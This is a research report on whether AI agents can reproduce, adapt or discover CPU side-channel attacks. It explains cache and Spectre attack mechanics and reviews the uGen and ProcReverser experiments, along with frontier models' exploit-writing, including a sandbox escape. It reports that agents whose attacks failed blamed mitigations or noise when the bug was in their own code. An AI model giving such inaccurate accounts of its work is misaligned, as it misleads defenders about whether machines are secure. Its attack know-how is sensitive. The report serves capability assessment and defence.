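# Whether Current AI Agents Can Find and Exploit Microarchitectural Side Channels

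## What is a microarchitectural side channel, and what does an attacker need?

A microarchitectural side channel lets one program learn another program's secrets from the traces they leave in the processor both programs share. The attacking program runs ordinary instructions, usually measures how long they take, and infers from the delays what the other program has been doing. It does this without guessing a password or reading memory that the operating system forbids it to read. Researchers have used such channels to recover encryption keys, log keystrokes and spy across the boundary between virtual machines, the simulated computers that let several cloud customers use one physical machine.

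Building these attacks has been slow work for a small number of experts. AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to run code and react to the results, might change that. An agent that could build these attacks would let people without this expertise carry them out, and would help defenders test their own machines. Agents also run code, often inside a sandbox (an environment that limits a program's access to the rest of the machine), but a sandboxed program usually still shares a processor with other programs.

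Programmers write for an instruction set such as x86 or Arm, a published specification of which instructions exist and what result each one gives. The microarchitecture is how a particular chip implements that specification, including its caches, predictors and arithmetic units. Two chips with the same instruction set compute the same results but may take quite different amounts of time. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot, 2025) attributes microarchitectural vulnerabilities to effects that the instruction set does not document.

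### Cache hits and misses

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. This helps because programs tend to use the same data again soon. Data moves into the cache in fixed-size blocks called lines, typically of 64 bytes. When the processor needs a value, it checks the cache first. Finding the value there is called a hit. Otherwise the access is a miss, and the processor fetches the whole line from memory and leaves a copy in the cache.

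Most processors have several levels of cache. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (Liu, Yarom and colleagues) gives typical access times of 4 clock cycles for a core's own small first-level cache, about 40 for the last-level cache that all cores on the chip share, and more than 150 for a miss that goes to memory.

A program can easily measure this gap. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 reads of each kind on a desktop Intel processor. Virtually every read from the first-level cache took 44 cycles, including measurement overhead, and over 98% of reads from memory took between 270 and 290. No read from memory took less than 200, so a single timing is enough to tell a hit from a miss. The gap is about 235 cycles, or just under 80 billionths of a second at three billion cycles per second.

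Suppose a victim program holds one secret bit and a table with two entries, A and B, on separate cache lines. It reads A if the bit is 0 and B if the bit is 1. Neither entry is in the cache beforehand, so after the victim has run, exactly one of them is. Anyone who can time a read of each entry learns the bit: if A takes 280 cycles and B takes fewer than 100, the bit is 1. The bit leaks because the victim used it to choose an address, and that address determined which entry was cached. If A and B were on the same line, reading either would bring in both, and the attacker would learn only that the victim had run.

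### Four kinds of attack

*PhotoFinish* (Hornetz, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cache attack as having three phases. The attacker puts the cache into a known state, the victim runs, and the attacker probes the cache to see what changed. Techniques differ in how they prepare and probe the cache.

Flush+Reload is the most direct technique. The attacker evicts a chosen line from every cache, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the line. A fast read means that the victim used the line in the meantime. This works only if the attacker and victim share the physical memory that holds the line. Operating systems create such sharing by keeping one copy of a common library for all the programs that use it, and some virtual-machine systems create it by merging identical pages of memory to save space. No program can alter the shared copy, but each can affect whether it is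 in the cache.

Yarom and Falkner tried the technique on GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. The version they attacked processed its secret key one bit at a time. For every bit it squared a number, and if the bit was 1 it also multiplied. The key bits 1011 therefore produce the sequence square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply. Instructions are cached just as data is, so an attacker who watches the cache lines that hold the squaring and multiplying code can work out the key from the sequence. On otherwise idle machines, Yarom and Falkner recovered an average of 98.7% of the key bits from a single signature or decryption when the attacking program and GnuPG ran under one operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines. Even on an idle machine, the attack can miss an access, for instance when the victim reads a line while the attacker is reloading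 it.

Prime+Probe does not need shared memory. It works because each line of memory can go into only one small group of slots in the cache, called a set. The attacker fills a set with its own data (the prime), waits, and then times reading that data back (the probe). If the victim has used the same set in the meantime, it has pushed out some of the attacker's data, and the probe is slow. In the toy example, A and B fall into different sets, so the attacker learns the bit by seeing which set is slow to probe.

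Probing a cache set is less precise than Flush+Reload. The last-level cache on Yarom and Falkner's desktop held 6 megabytes in 64-byte lines, with 12 lines to a set, for a total of 98,304 lines and 8,192 sets. A machine with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 134 million lines, so about 16,000 map to each set. The attacker can infer from a slow probe only that some program touched one of those lines, whereas Flush+Reload would have identified which one.

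Liu and colleagues nonetheless made Prime+Probe work between virtual machines that shared neither memory nor a core, and extracted keys from GnuPG. This is much harder than attacking a core's own first-level cache. The attacker does not know which of the thousands of sets matters, and cannot see the physical addresses that decide which data lands in which set. Probing one set takes about ten times as long as it does in the first-level cache. The victim's private caches also satisfy most of its reads, so little of its activity would normally reach the shared cache. To find the right set, Liu and colleagues monitored one set after another for the pattern of accesses over time that the encryption algorithm should produce.

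On their own, both techniques need a victim that already uses its secret to choose an address. Spectre-class attacks create that behaviour in a victim that lacks it. A processor may have to wait several hundred cycles for a value from memory that determines which way a program should branch. In the meantime, it predicts the direction and keeps executing. If the prediction is wrong, it restores its registers and discards the results. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this clean-up is incomplete.

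Some programs accept an index from outside, check that it lies within a table, and only then look up the entry. To exploit such a program, an attacker first sends valid indexes until the processor's branch predictor predicts that the check will pass, then sends an index that points far beyond the table, at a secret. While the processor waits for the table's length, it speculatively reads one byte of the secret and uses that byte to choose a location to read in a second table. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the result, but the line from the second table stays in the cache. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker times reads of 256 locations, and the fast one reveals the byte. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the weakness on processors from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

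*SMoTherSpectre* (Bhattacharyya, Sorniotti and colleagues, 2019) argues that Spectre was so disruptive because it does not rely on poor choices by the victim's programmer. The program in the example checks its input correctly. The attacker still has to find a suitable sequence of instructions in the victim, and such sequences are often rare.

Many processors run two programs on one core at the same time, and the two compete for its execution units. Contention channels exploit this competition and don't involve the cache. Bhattacharyya and colleagues timed a run of 1,200 identical instructions. It took 1,214 cycles on average when the neighbouring program used the same units and 674 when it used a different one, a factor of 1.8. If a victim multiplies only when a key bit is 1, an attacker who keeps the multiplier busy will notice the slowdown. Contention leaves no trace, so the attacker must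 measure while the victim is working. Brumley (2018), in *CVE-2018-5407*, announced an attack of this type that took a private key from a server running OpenSSL, the library behind many encrypted web connections. Because the attack does not rely on memory, some earlier fixes for cache leaks did not protect against it.

### Side channels and covert channels

A covert channel uses the same physical effects as a side channel, but one program deliberately leaks data to another that cooperates with it. The idea goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which Lampson asked how to stop an untrusted program from passing on the data it processes. Even if all files and messages were blocked, the program could vary its load on the machine, and an accomplice could detect the changes in speed. Lampson noted that a suitable code would get the message through reliably however small the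 effect, though perhaps very slowly.

Information theory puts a number on this. If a channel carries C bits per second and a fraction p of them arrive wrong, its true capacity is

T = C × (1 + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + p log₂ p).

*Side-Channel Security* (Gruss and Czerny, 2025) lists a Prime+Probe channel in a virtualised setting that carries 600 kilobits per second with a 1% error rate. The formula gives a usable capacity of 552 kilobits per second. At an error rate of one half, the received bits are no better than random guesses, so the capacity is zero.

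A covert channel is much easier to build than a side channel because, as *NetSpectre* (2018) notes in its account of cache attacks, the attacker controls both the sender and the receiver. A cooperating sender can repeat itself, slow down and keep to an agreed clock, whereas a victim does its work once, on its own schedule, and perhaps for only a few instructions. In contention experiments, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the victim's revealing instructions were harder to detect when it ran fewer of them. They could distinguish 32 such instructions statistically in every measurement setting they tried, 4 in 83% of settings, and a single one in 48%.

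A working covert channel proves that the hardware leaks, but it is little evidence that anyone could steal a key through it. Research papers are not always careful about this distinction. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviewed 83 papers on side-channel attacks from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found that 59 reported the raw speed of a covert channel, a benchmark inherited from the field's early papers. Spectre has features of both covert channels and side channels. The wrongly executed instructions act as the sender in a covert channel, but the victim never agreed to run them.

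### Five requirements

Security researchers state in advance what they assume an attacker can do. *SCHERI* (2026), a processor design that aims to stop Spectre-class leaks, gives a fairly standard version. The attacker can run untrusted code on the victim's processor, trigger the victim with chosen inputs, mistrain the branch predictors, cause contention and observe timing. Adding the practical work that such a definition leaves out, an attack usually needs five things:

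1. Control over low-level execution. The attacker must decide which addresses the processor reads and in what order, and Flush+Reload in its basic form also needs an instruction that evicts a line. Native code, which the processor runs directly, gives this control. Code that passes through an interpreter or a browser gives less of it, though Kocher and colleagues did carry out a Spectre attack from JavaScript.
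2. A way to measure time. The difference between a hit and a miss is under a ten-millionth of a second, too short for a coarse clock to register unaided. Attackers have ways around a missing clock, and Hornetz and colleagues observe the difference without reading one.
3. Hardware in common with the victim. A contention attack of Brumley's type needs the same physical core. Prime+Probe on the last-level cache needs only the same processor chip, and Flush+Reload needs shared memory pages as well. Attackers in a cloud must therefore first achieve co-location, that is, get their program onto the victim's physical machine. *NetSpectre*, which reads memory over a network, is an exception to the rule that the attacker must run code locally.
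4. Calibration to the machine. On a Dell server Yarom and Falkner measured about 230 cycles for a read from memory, against 270 to 290 on the desktop, and inside a virtual machine a few reads took over 6,000. Across instruction sets the gap widens: Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026), in *uGen*, found that a dividing line between hit and miss tuned for x86 consistently fails on Arm, where the right value is nearly ten times smaller.
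5. A victim whose behaviour depends on a secret. Careful cryptographic programmers write code that takes the same branches and reads the same addresses whatever the key. Such code gives an ordinary cache attack nothing to see. Spectre relaxes this requirement without abolishing it, since the victim must still contain instructions that leak when the processor runs them by mistake.

An attack fails if any one of these requirements is missing, so a defender can intervene at each of them. A sandbox can withhold a timer or a shared core, but calibration takes skill and patience, which an agent might supply where a human attacker lacks them.

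### Four levels of ability

Reports that an AI system "can do" side-channel attacks may mean any of four things. The system may reproduce a known attack against a test victim, producing what security researchers call a proof of concept. It may adapt a known attack to a processor that has no working version available. It may discover a leak that nobody has described. Or it may steal a secret it does not already know from a real target, meaning software that was not written for the test. This report calls these reproduction, adaptation, discovery and theft.

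Reproducing a known attack is the least demanding task. Published code exists for most well-known attacks, and the experimenter usually writes the victim program so that it leaks. For their native-code demonstration, Kocher and colleagues wrote a simple program, put a secret in its memory and read the secret out. Because the experimenter knows the secret, they can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

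Working attack code may depend on settings that happen to suit the machine it came from. Gruss and Czerny describe an example involving Prime+Probe, which has to clear a cache set. On older processors, which discard the oldest line first, the attacker only needs to read as many of its own lines as the set can hold. Haswell, a later Intel generation, uses a different, undocumented rule, and there the same procedure cleared the set only 75% of the time. A pattern of reads worked out for that chip succeeded more than 99.97% of the time. Nothing in the original attack code would have revealed the problem. Fayolle and colleagues warn that such undocumented changes in any new processor generation can stop an attack from working. Of the papers for which the number of test platforms was relevant, 20.7% had tested on only one.

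Someone adapting a known attack can adjust the program until the expected signal appears, but someone looking for a new side channel doesn't know what signal to expect. Weber and Schwarz (2023), in *CPU Fuzzing*, describe the manual method as a cycle of reading documentation and patents, developing ideas and testing them that researchers must repeat for each new processor. Their program, Osiris, searches blindly instead. It assembles short sequences of instructions in three roles, one to reset the processor's state, one to disturb it and one to measure, and checks whether the disturbance changes how long the measurement takes. x86 has over 3,000 instructions, so even one instruction per role allows 27 billion combinations. In four days, Osiris reproduced two known side channels and found four new ones, which led to one new attack.

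Osiris shows that success at one of the four levels does not imply ability at the levels below it. It reached discovery with no built-in knowledge of caches and no ability to steal data. An agent that finds a new timing difference by running many experiments may also lack both.

An attacker who can measure a timing difference still has a lot of work to do to recover a secret from it. Austa and colleagues, who tested three commercial processors for 88 known types of cache leak, note that whether a measurable leak can be exploited in practice depends on the victim program. On a real target, the attacker faces noise from other programs, does not know where the secret is, and has no correct answer to check results against. Published attacks are often not tested under these conditions. In the review by Fayolle and colleagues, 37% of the relevant papers had no evaluation of how well the attack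 tolerated noise, and 16.9% had benchmarks only from highly controlled or simplified settings.

Small error rates also matter more when stealing a key than in a demonstration. Suppose an attack reads each bit of a 384-bit key correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of getting the whole key right in one pass is 0.99 to the power 384, or about 2%. An attacker can often correct the errors by repeating the measurement, which requires the victim to use the same key again, or by working out the doubtful bits mathematically, which requires further expertise.

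It can be hard to say whether an academic attack on real software counts as theft, since most take place on a machine that the researchers own and have configured. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attacked the OpenSSH server, which is in daily use, and built a method for determining four bits of its key. Brumley and colleagues took an entire key from a version of OpenSSL with a weakness that had been public since 2009 and that the library's developers had only recently fixed. They used a new channel, but a thief who finds an unpatched server may not need to discover a new channel or a new flaw.

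## Can language models write a working version of a known attack?

Reproducing a known attack is the least demanding of the four levels, and an experiment from May 2026 tests it directly. Dipta and colleagues built uGen, a system in which language models write side-channel attacks, run them on real processors and revise the code until it works or they reach a limit. Three models released in 2024 and 2025 mostly failed when they had only their own knowledge. When they could consult short reference documents, the same models produced working programs in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, the attack and the processor. The significance of this result depends on where the documents came from and what the researchers counted as working.

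### The task

uGen covers two attacks. One is Prime+Probe. The other is Spectre-v1, the form of Spectre that gets past a program's check on an index. The models were GPT-4o (released by OpenAI in May 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) and Qwen3-Coder (July 2025), an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

Dipta and colleagues expected both attacks to be hard for language models because few complete implementations exist to learn from and a working attack depends on effects that the source code does not show. When GPT-4o tried Spectre-v1, its program contained recognisable versions of the right steps, but two were in the wrong place. As a result, the processor finished checking the index before any speculation was needed, and the program leaked nothing. A misplaced line in an ordinary program tends to cause a crash or a wrong answer that alerts the programmer, but this program had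 no fault in its syntax or logic.

The researchers wrote a problem statement by hand for each attack and victim. Their example for Spectre-v1 names a secret string, gives the victim function in full, and forbids the model to alter that function or read the secret directly. The model has to write the rest of the code. To see where attempts went wrong, the researchers marked the essential components of a working implementation of each attack, such as training the branch predictor or timing a read. They counted 12 components for Spectre-v1 and 8 for Prime+Probe.

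uGen gives the model two roles. A "programmer" agent writes the code, and a "reflector" agent runs it, checks whether anything leaked and sends back criticism. Both can compile and run programs, as most coding agents can. They also have three tools for examining the hardware. One reports the size and layout of the caches, another reads the processor's own counts of events such as cache misses, and the last measures hits and misses on the machine and recommends a dividing line between them.

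### Results without reference documents

In the first experiment, on an AMD Ryzen 9 processor, each model made ten attempts at each attack with no reference material. GPT-4o produced a working Spectre-v1 attack in two of its ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder never did, and no model produced a working Prime+Probe.

The models often came close. Qwen3-Coder got each component of Spectre-v1 right in more than half of its runs, but never got all of them right in the same run, and a single faulty component stops the leak. Suppose a model gets each of the 12 components right with the same probability, independently of the others. At 90% per component, the whole attack works in 28% of attempts (0.9¹²). At 80% this falls to 7%, and at 50% to about one attempt in 4,000. A model can therefore get most of an attack right and still almost never write one that works, unless feedback from failed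 runs helps it find the remaining mistakes. The feedback rarely helped enough in these runs, which allowed up to eight attempts at repair.

The models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on Spectre-v1 because it never put the steps of the main loop in the right order. It did best on Prime+Probe, where it reliably found groups of addresses that would fill a cache set, which GPT-4o could not do. But no model arranged those addresses in the form the rest of the attack needed.

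Ten runs per model are too few to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 3% to 56% for two successes in ten runs, and 0% to 31% for none. These results therefore don't show that GPT-4o knew more about Spectre than a model released a year later.

A low success rate also doesn't mean much when attempts are easy to make and check. If GPT-4o's true rate was 20%, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of producing at least one working program, and someone who planted the secret would know at once which program it was. A model from 2024 could therefore already reproduce Spectre-v1 for a patient user with the right tools, but there is no such evidence for Prime+Probe.

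### Where the reference documents came from

uGen supplies knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt without changing the model itself. How Dipta and colleagues obtained that text is the important part here.

The researchers started with working attacks, removed one component at a time and asked the model to fill the gap. If it could, it needed no help with that component. If it repeatedly failed, another agent compared the failed attempts with the working code and wrote a short document explaining why the component matters, how to implement it and where it belongs. The researchers accepted the document once the model could use it to repair the gap in four runs out of five. When automatic revision did not reach that threshold, a human expert told the system what to add, change or delete.

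For Spectre-v1, Claude Sonnet 4 needed five documents and no expert help. Qwen3-Coder needed six documents, one of which an expert revised, and GPT-4o needed eight, five of which an expert revised. Every model had failed at Prime+Probe unaided, but Claude Sonnet 4 needed only two documents for it, Qwen3-Coder three and GPT-4o four, all without an expert.

The documents were quite specific to each model. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's documents to the other two models, success rates fell significantly. Models often skipped a step unless the document explained why it was essential, but when a document explained too much, they lost track of some of the instructions.

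This makes uGen's later results weaker evidence of understanding than they first appear. The documents contain no finished attack, but the system extracted them from one and chose their contents based on what each model got wrong. An agent that searched the web for papers on Spectre would find much of the same information, but nothing so well matched to its own mistakes.

However, Claude Sonnet 4 needed little help. Given five short documents, written and corrected without an expert, it produced a working Spectre attack in nine of ten runs, up from none. This suggests a few specific gaps in its knowledge. It also means that someone who already has a working attack could automate most of the preparation. uGen offers no similar method for an attack that nobody has yet got to work, because there would be nothing to extract the documents from.

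### Which kind of help mattered

Dipta and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder on Spectre-v1 in four configurations to separate the effects of documents, tools and the division into two roles. They ran each configuration ten times on an Arm Neoverse-N1 processor, and all four could compile and run code.

| Agents | Hardware tools | Reference documents | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No | 0 of 10 |
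| One | Yes | Yes | 5 of 10 |
| Two | No | Yes | 1 of 10 |
| Two | Yes | Yes | 7 of 10 |

The single agent without documents had everything that a human expert would use to debug an attack, and it still failed every time. It made some of the errors already described, leaving out steps or putting them in the wrong place. When a program leaked nothing, the agent often blamed mitigations (defences built into the processor or operating system) or noise on the machine, even though the fault was in its own code. It then stopped before it had a working attack.

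This error is awkward because the excuse is sometimes true. Mitigations do block attacks, and noise does hide signals. A human researcher who sees no leak has to consider the same explanations, and usually tests them by checking each part of the attack separately. A defender who uses an agent to test a server might read "the mitigations blocked the attack" as good news, even though the agent never wrote an attack that could have worked on any machine.

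Adding documents raised the success rate from 0% to 50%, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The hardware tools mattered at least as much. When two agents had the documents, seven runs succeeded with the tools and only one without them. Without the tools, the reflector could not distinguish a badly calibrated attack from a badly written one, and the programmer relied on assumptions from its training data, including timing values that suit x86 processors but fail on Arm.

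The evidence for using two agents is weaker. Dipta and colleagues argue that an agent judging its own code tends to rationalise failures, so a separate reviewer should help. That is plausible, but the single agent succeeded five times and the two agents seven. If the two designs were equally good, about 65% of such experiments would show a gap at least that large. Their conclusion that uGen succeeds only with documents, separate roles and hardware feedback combined also seems inconsistent with the single agent's success in half of its runs.

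The table has no row for two agents with tools but no documents. The first experiment on the AMD machine nearly fills this gap. Qwen3-Coder played both roles without documents, and it again failed in all ten runs. The documents seem to have been necessary, at least for this model.

### Results with the full system

With the documents ready, each model wrote both attacks from scratch, ten times each, on the AMD processor.

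| Model | Spectre-v1: success | Cost | Time | Prime+Probe: success | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | $3.01 | 351 s | 70% | $1.57 | 223 s |
| GPT-4o | 60% | $2.30 | 281 s | 70% | $1.15 | 252 s |
| Qwen3-Coder | 70% | $1.25 | 349 s | 80% | $1.22 | 428 s |

A run took roughly four to seven minutes and cost $1.15 to $3.01. The paper's abstract reports a working program for $1.25 in under four minutes, but no row of the results matches both figures. Qwen3-Coder's Spectre-v1 cost $1.25 but took almost six minutes. The only average below four minutes is Claude Sonnet 4's Prime+Probe, which cost $1.57. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since either price is trivial compared with the cost of days or weeks of an expert's time.

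If the costs are averages over all ten runs, dividing them by the success rates gives between $1.53 and $3.83 per working program. Retrying makes up for most of the unreliability. With GPT-4o's 60% success rate on Spectre-v1, three attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one working program. The cost per program excludes preparing the documents and the expert's time, though that work is needed only once for each model and attack.

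Most of the differences in price and speed have ordinary causes. Claude Sonnet 4 was expensive because it wrote long comments and explanations, which the system passed from agent to agent. Qwen3-Coder was slow on Prime+Probe because its code often crashed or failed to compile, and each repair took another round.

Most of the remaining failures were programming errors. Several Prime+Probe programs crashed. Others put the prime and the probe into one procedure, so the attacker checked the cache before the victim had run. A human expert would spot that mistake immediately, because the attack requires the victim to run between the two steps.

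### Other processors and other victims

Dipta and colleagues repeated the test on an Intel Tiger Lake laptop processor and the Arm Neoverse-N1 to check whether the results held beyond a single AMD machine. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a working Spectre-v1 attack in 80% of runs on Intel, 90% on AMD and 100% on Arm. GPT-4o succeeded in 60% of runs and Qwen3-Coder in 70% on all three processors. For Prime+Probe, every model succeeded in 70% or 80% of runs on each processor.

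Across both attacks, the three models together succeeded in 44 of 60 runs on each of the Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The exact tie is a coincidence, but the success rate did not visibly drop on the Arm chip, even though it has a different instruction set, timer and cache layout. According to Dipta and colleagues, most of the remaining failures came from errors in reasoning and implementation, while the hardware information was accurate.

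This is partly adaptation, the second of the four levels. Nobody rewrote the attacks by hand to fit each chip, which is the tedious work that has kept many published attacks tied to the machine they came from. But uGen's tools did much of the fitting. The calibration tool selects a suitable timer for the processor, takes the measurements and passes a recommended value to the model, which then has to use it correctly. Spectre-v1 was also already known to affect all three kinds of processor. A chip with an undocumented rule for replacing cache lines, like the Haswell processors that Gruss and Czerny discuss, would be a harder test.

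Dipta and colleagues also changed the victim code. Kocher has published 15 short functions that are vulnerable to Spectre-v1 in slightly different ways, and the researchers chose five that a standard attack cannot exploit without changes. Each model had five runs per function. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 18 of its 25 runs, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder in 16 each. The success rates for single functions range from 40% to 80%, but one run changes a rate by 20 percentage points, so the variation between functions is probably not meaningful.

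These results make it less likely that the models simply copied existing code. Much of the generated code resembled the reference implementations, GPT-4o's most closely, but a program copied whole would not have worked on these five functions. However, the models received each function in the problem statement and were told it was vulnerable. Finding such a function in a large program, and a way to send it chosen inputs, is a different task and a large part of the work in practice.

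### What counted as a working attack

For Spectre-v1, a run succeeded if the program recovered at least half of the secret's bytes. The example secret in the problem statement has 15 characters, so eight correct ones would be enough. Guessing that many is practically impossible, so a program that passes without cheating has leaked information through the processor. Recovering half the secret is enough for uGen's purpose, which is to show that a machine is vulnerable.

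Recovering only some of the bytes may not be enough for an attacker. If half the bytes of a 128-bit encryption key are missing, about 18 billion billion possibilities remain. An attacker can try reading the missing bytes again, and the programs were supposed to print a confidence score for each byte, which would help identify the doubtful ones. But an attacker can't check the output against the right answer, as the researchers could.

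The criterion for Prime+Probe is much weaker. The program had to time its probe with and without the victim running in between, and the two times had to differ by at least five clock cycles. That is about 2% of the 235-cycle gap Yarom and Falkner measured between a first-level cache hit and a read from memory. A five-cycle difference can be genuine if it persists over many repetitions. But meeting the criterion shows only that one piece of code can detect another's use of a cache set, which a program can do without recovering a single bit of a secret.

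The components that uGen requires for Prime+Probe include the victim's code and the addresses it uses, so the model wrote both the attacker and the victim, as it would for a covert channel. Liu and colleagues had to search thousands of cache sets for the one that an encryption program was using, whereas here the attack program already had this information. Prime+Probe and Spectre-v1 each succeeded in 66 of 90 runs across the three processors, but a success at Spectre-v1 is considerably stronger evidence that a model can write a working attack.

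The experiment made all five requirements for a real attack easier to meet. The models wrote native code, had a precise timer, and shared a processor with a victim that the researchers had selected because it leaks. A tool handled the calibration, and the system ran each program on one fixed core. These conditions are reasonable for a system meant to help defenders test their own machines, but they limit what can be learned from uGen about theft. Dipta and colleagues do not claim to have attacked software in use, let alone a stranger's machine in a cloud.

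The uGen paper argues that the tool helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders need only a harmless demonstration, while attackers would still have a lot of work to do. It also predicts that malware writers will use language models to get past the difficulty of these attacks. Both can be true, and for Spectre-v1 the immediate gain to an attacker is small anyway, since working demonstrations have been public for years. The larger change is that adapting one to a new chip or a new victim function now costs a few dollars, which saves labour for both attackers and defenders.

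Some models may refuse such requests. Dipta and colleagues report that certain models offered only an outline of the steps instead of working code. The researchers did not try to get around these refusals. Several other open models, including versions of DeepSeek and Llama, dropped out because they could not operate the tools reliably.

### How much the age of the models matters

uGen's models were already old when the results came out. By December 2026, GPT-4o was two and a half years old and the other two about a year and a half. Over that period AI agents became much better at programming, and the question is whether that improvement carries over to side channels.

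METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and that the update, which added much longer tasks, found some abilities still growing exponentially. At one doubling every four months, horizons would have grown roughly 23-fold, or four and a half doublings, in the 18 months between the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and the update.

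Time horizon estimates for individual models are less certain than the overall trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

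*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that equal multiples of human time do not always represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so progress within that range looks more impressive than it is. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship is close to what METR assumes. Cotra gives a rise from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6. Both figures are well above 30 minutes, so this objection does little to diminish the rise.

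Writing a Spectre demonstration resembles METR's tasks in some ways. Those tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and uGen's problem statements fit that description. But a horizon is an average over many tasks. METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. We can't tell from a current model's horizon which group Prime+Probe would fall into.

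The blog post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, from April 2026, reports that AI models became far better at exploiting software over the preceding three to four months. It attributes the improvement to agents that run their code and learn from the result, whereas models in 2025 mostly read source code and produced reports that were often worthless. The same month, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced an Anthropic model that was strikingly good at exploiting software. Anthropic reports that it produced a web browser attack that combined four vulnerabilities and broke out of two layers of sandboxing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a step change, mainly because it could turn separate weaknesses into complete attacks.

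By October the targets included some of the most widely used browsers and operating systems. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains that an unreleased model built. Two need only one click from a user of Chrome or Safari, and another takes control of a Linux machine without any click. Writing any of these requires getting many dependent steps right in sequence, which uGen's models failed to do for Spectre-v1.

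These attacks exploit mistakes in software, though, and the feedback they give differs from that of side-channel attacks. An agent that is close to exploiting a memory error usually sees a crash, which contains information about what to try next, while an almost correct side-channel attack produces timings that look like noise. In one of the Mythos Preview results, the model bypassed KASLR, a defence that hides the location of the operating system's core in memory. Attackers can do that by measuring time or by using an ordinary software bug that reveals an address, so a KASLR bypass does not by itself demonstrate skill with side channels.

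Even so, the best models of late 2026 can probably write a working Spectre-v1 attack without uGen's documents. GPT-4o did so in two of ten runs. The other two models lacked a few components that short explanations could supply, and an agent that can work through a day-long programming task should be able to write its own calibration tool. Success at Prime+Probe is less certain because no model in the experiment managed it unaided, but the missing piece there was also a programming problem.

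Better programming skills might not break models' habit of explaining away failed attacks. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When there is no known secret to check against, a model needs that kind of judgement to decide whether an attack program that recovers nothing has a bug or is running on a secure processor. The configuration in which Qwen3-Coder failed all ten times, with one agent, all the tools and no documents, would be a good test for a current model, particularly on a mix of vulnerable and protected machines. At uGen's prices, ten runs would have cost about thirty dollars at most.

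## Can agents find leaks that nobody has described to them?

uGen's reference documents came from finished attacks, so the same method cannot help with an attack that nobody has built. Someone looking for a new leak has to begin with the processor. They run small experiments on a chip whose internal design is secret, work out how its caches and predictors behave, and look for behaviour that could expose a secret. Agents built on language models can now do much of the early part of this work. There is far less evidence that they can do the rest, and the programs with the best record of finding new hardware leaks contain no language model at all.

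### Learning how an unfamiliar processor behaves

Chip makers rarely publish the details that matter for a Spectre-class attack, such as how many branches the predictor remembers or which instructions stop the processor from running ahead. Security researchers infer these details by timing test programs, a method called black-box reverse engineering, and often have to redesign the experiments for each new chip. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to do this work.

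The system takes a question about a processor, the form the answer should have, and remote access to the chip. Five agents, all running GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, then divide the work. A Designer plans an experiment, including the controls and the numbers that would support or contradict each answer. A Reviewer decides whether the plan can distinguish between competing explanations. A Generator writes the test program, a Diagnostician works out why failed programs failed, and an Analyst draws the conclusion. In one attempt, the Designer may go through up to ten plans, and the Generator may repair a failed program up to ten times.

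The researchers wrote 26 questions based on the conditions that known Spectre attacks need. A few are about facts found on a specification sheet, such as the size of the first-level cache. Others are about behaviour that manufacturers rarely document, such as whether one program's branches can influence the processor's predictions about another program, or how many instructions the processor runs before it discards a wrong prediction.

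Two processors had known answers for scoring. The XuanTie C910 is a commercial chip that uses RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may adopt. Its public design files, its manuals, and earlier experiments provided answers to 16 of the questions. The other existed only in gem5, a program that simulates chip designs, and its source code and settings provided 20 answers. The agents saw neither the answers nor the settings.

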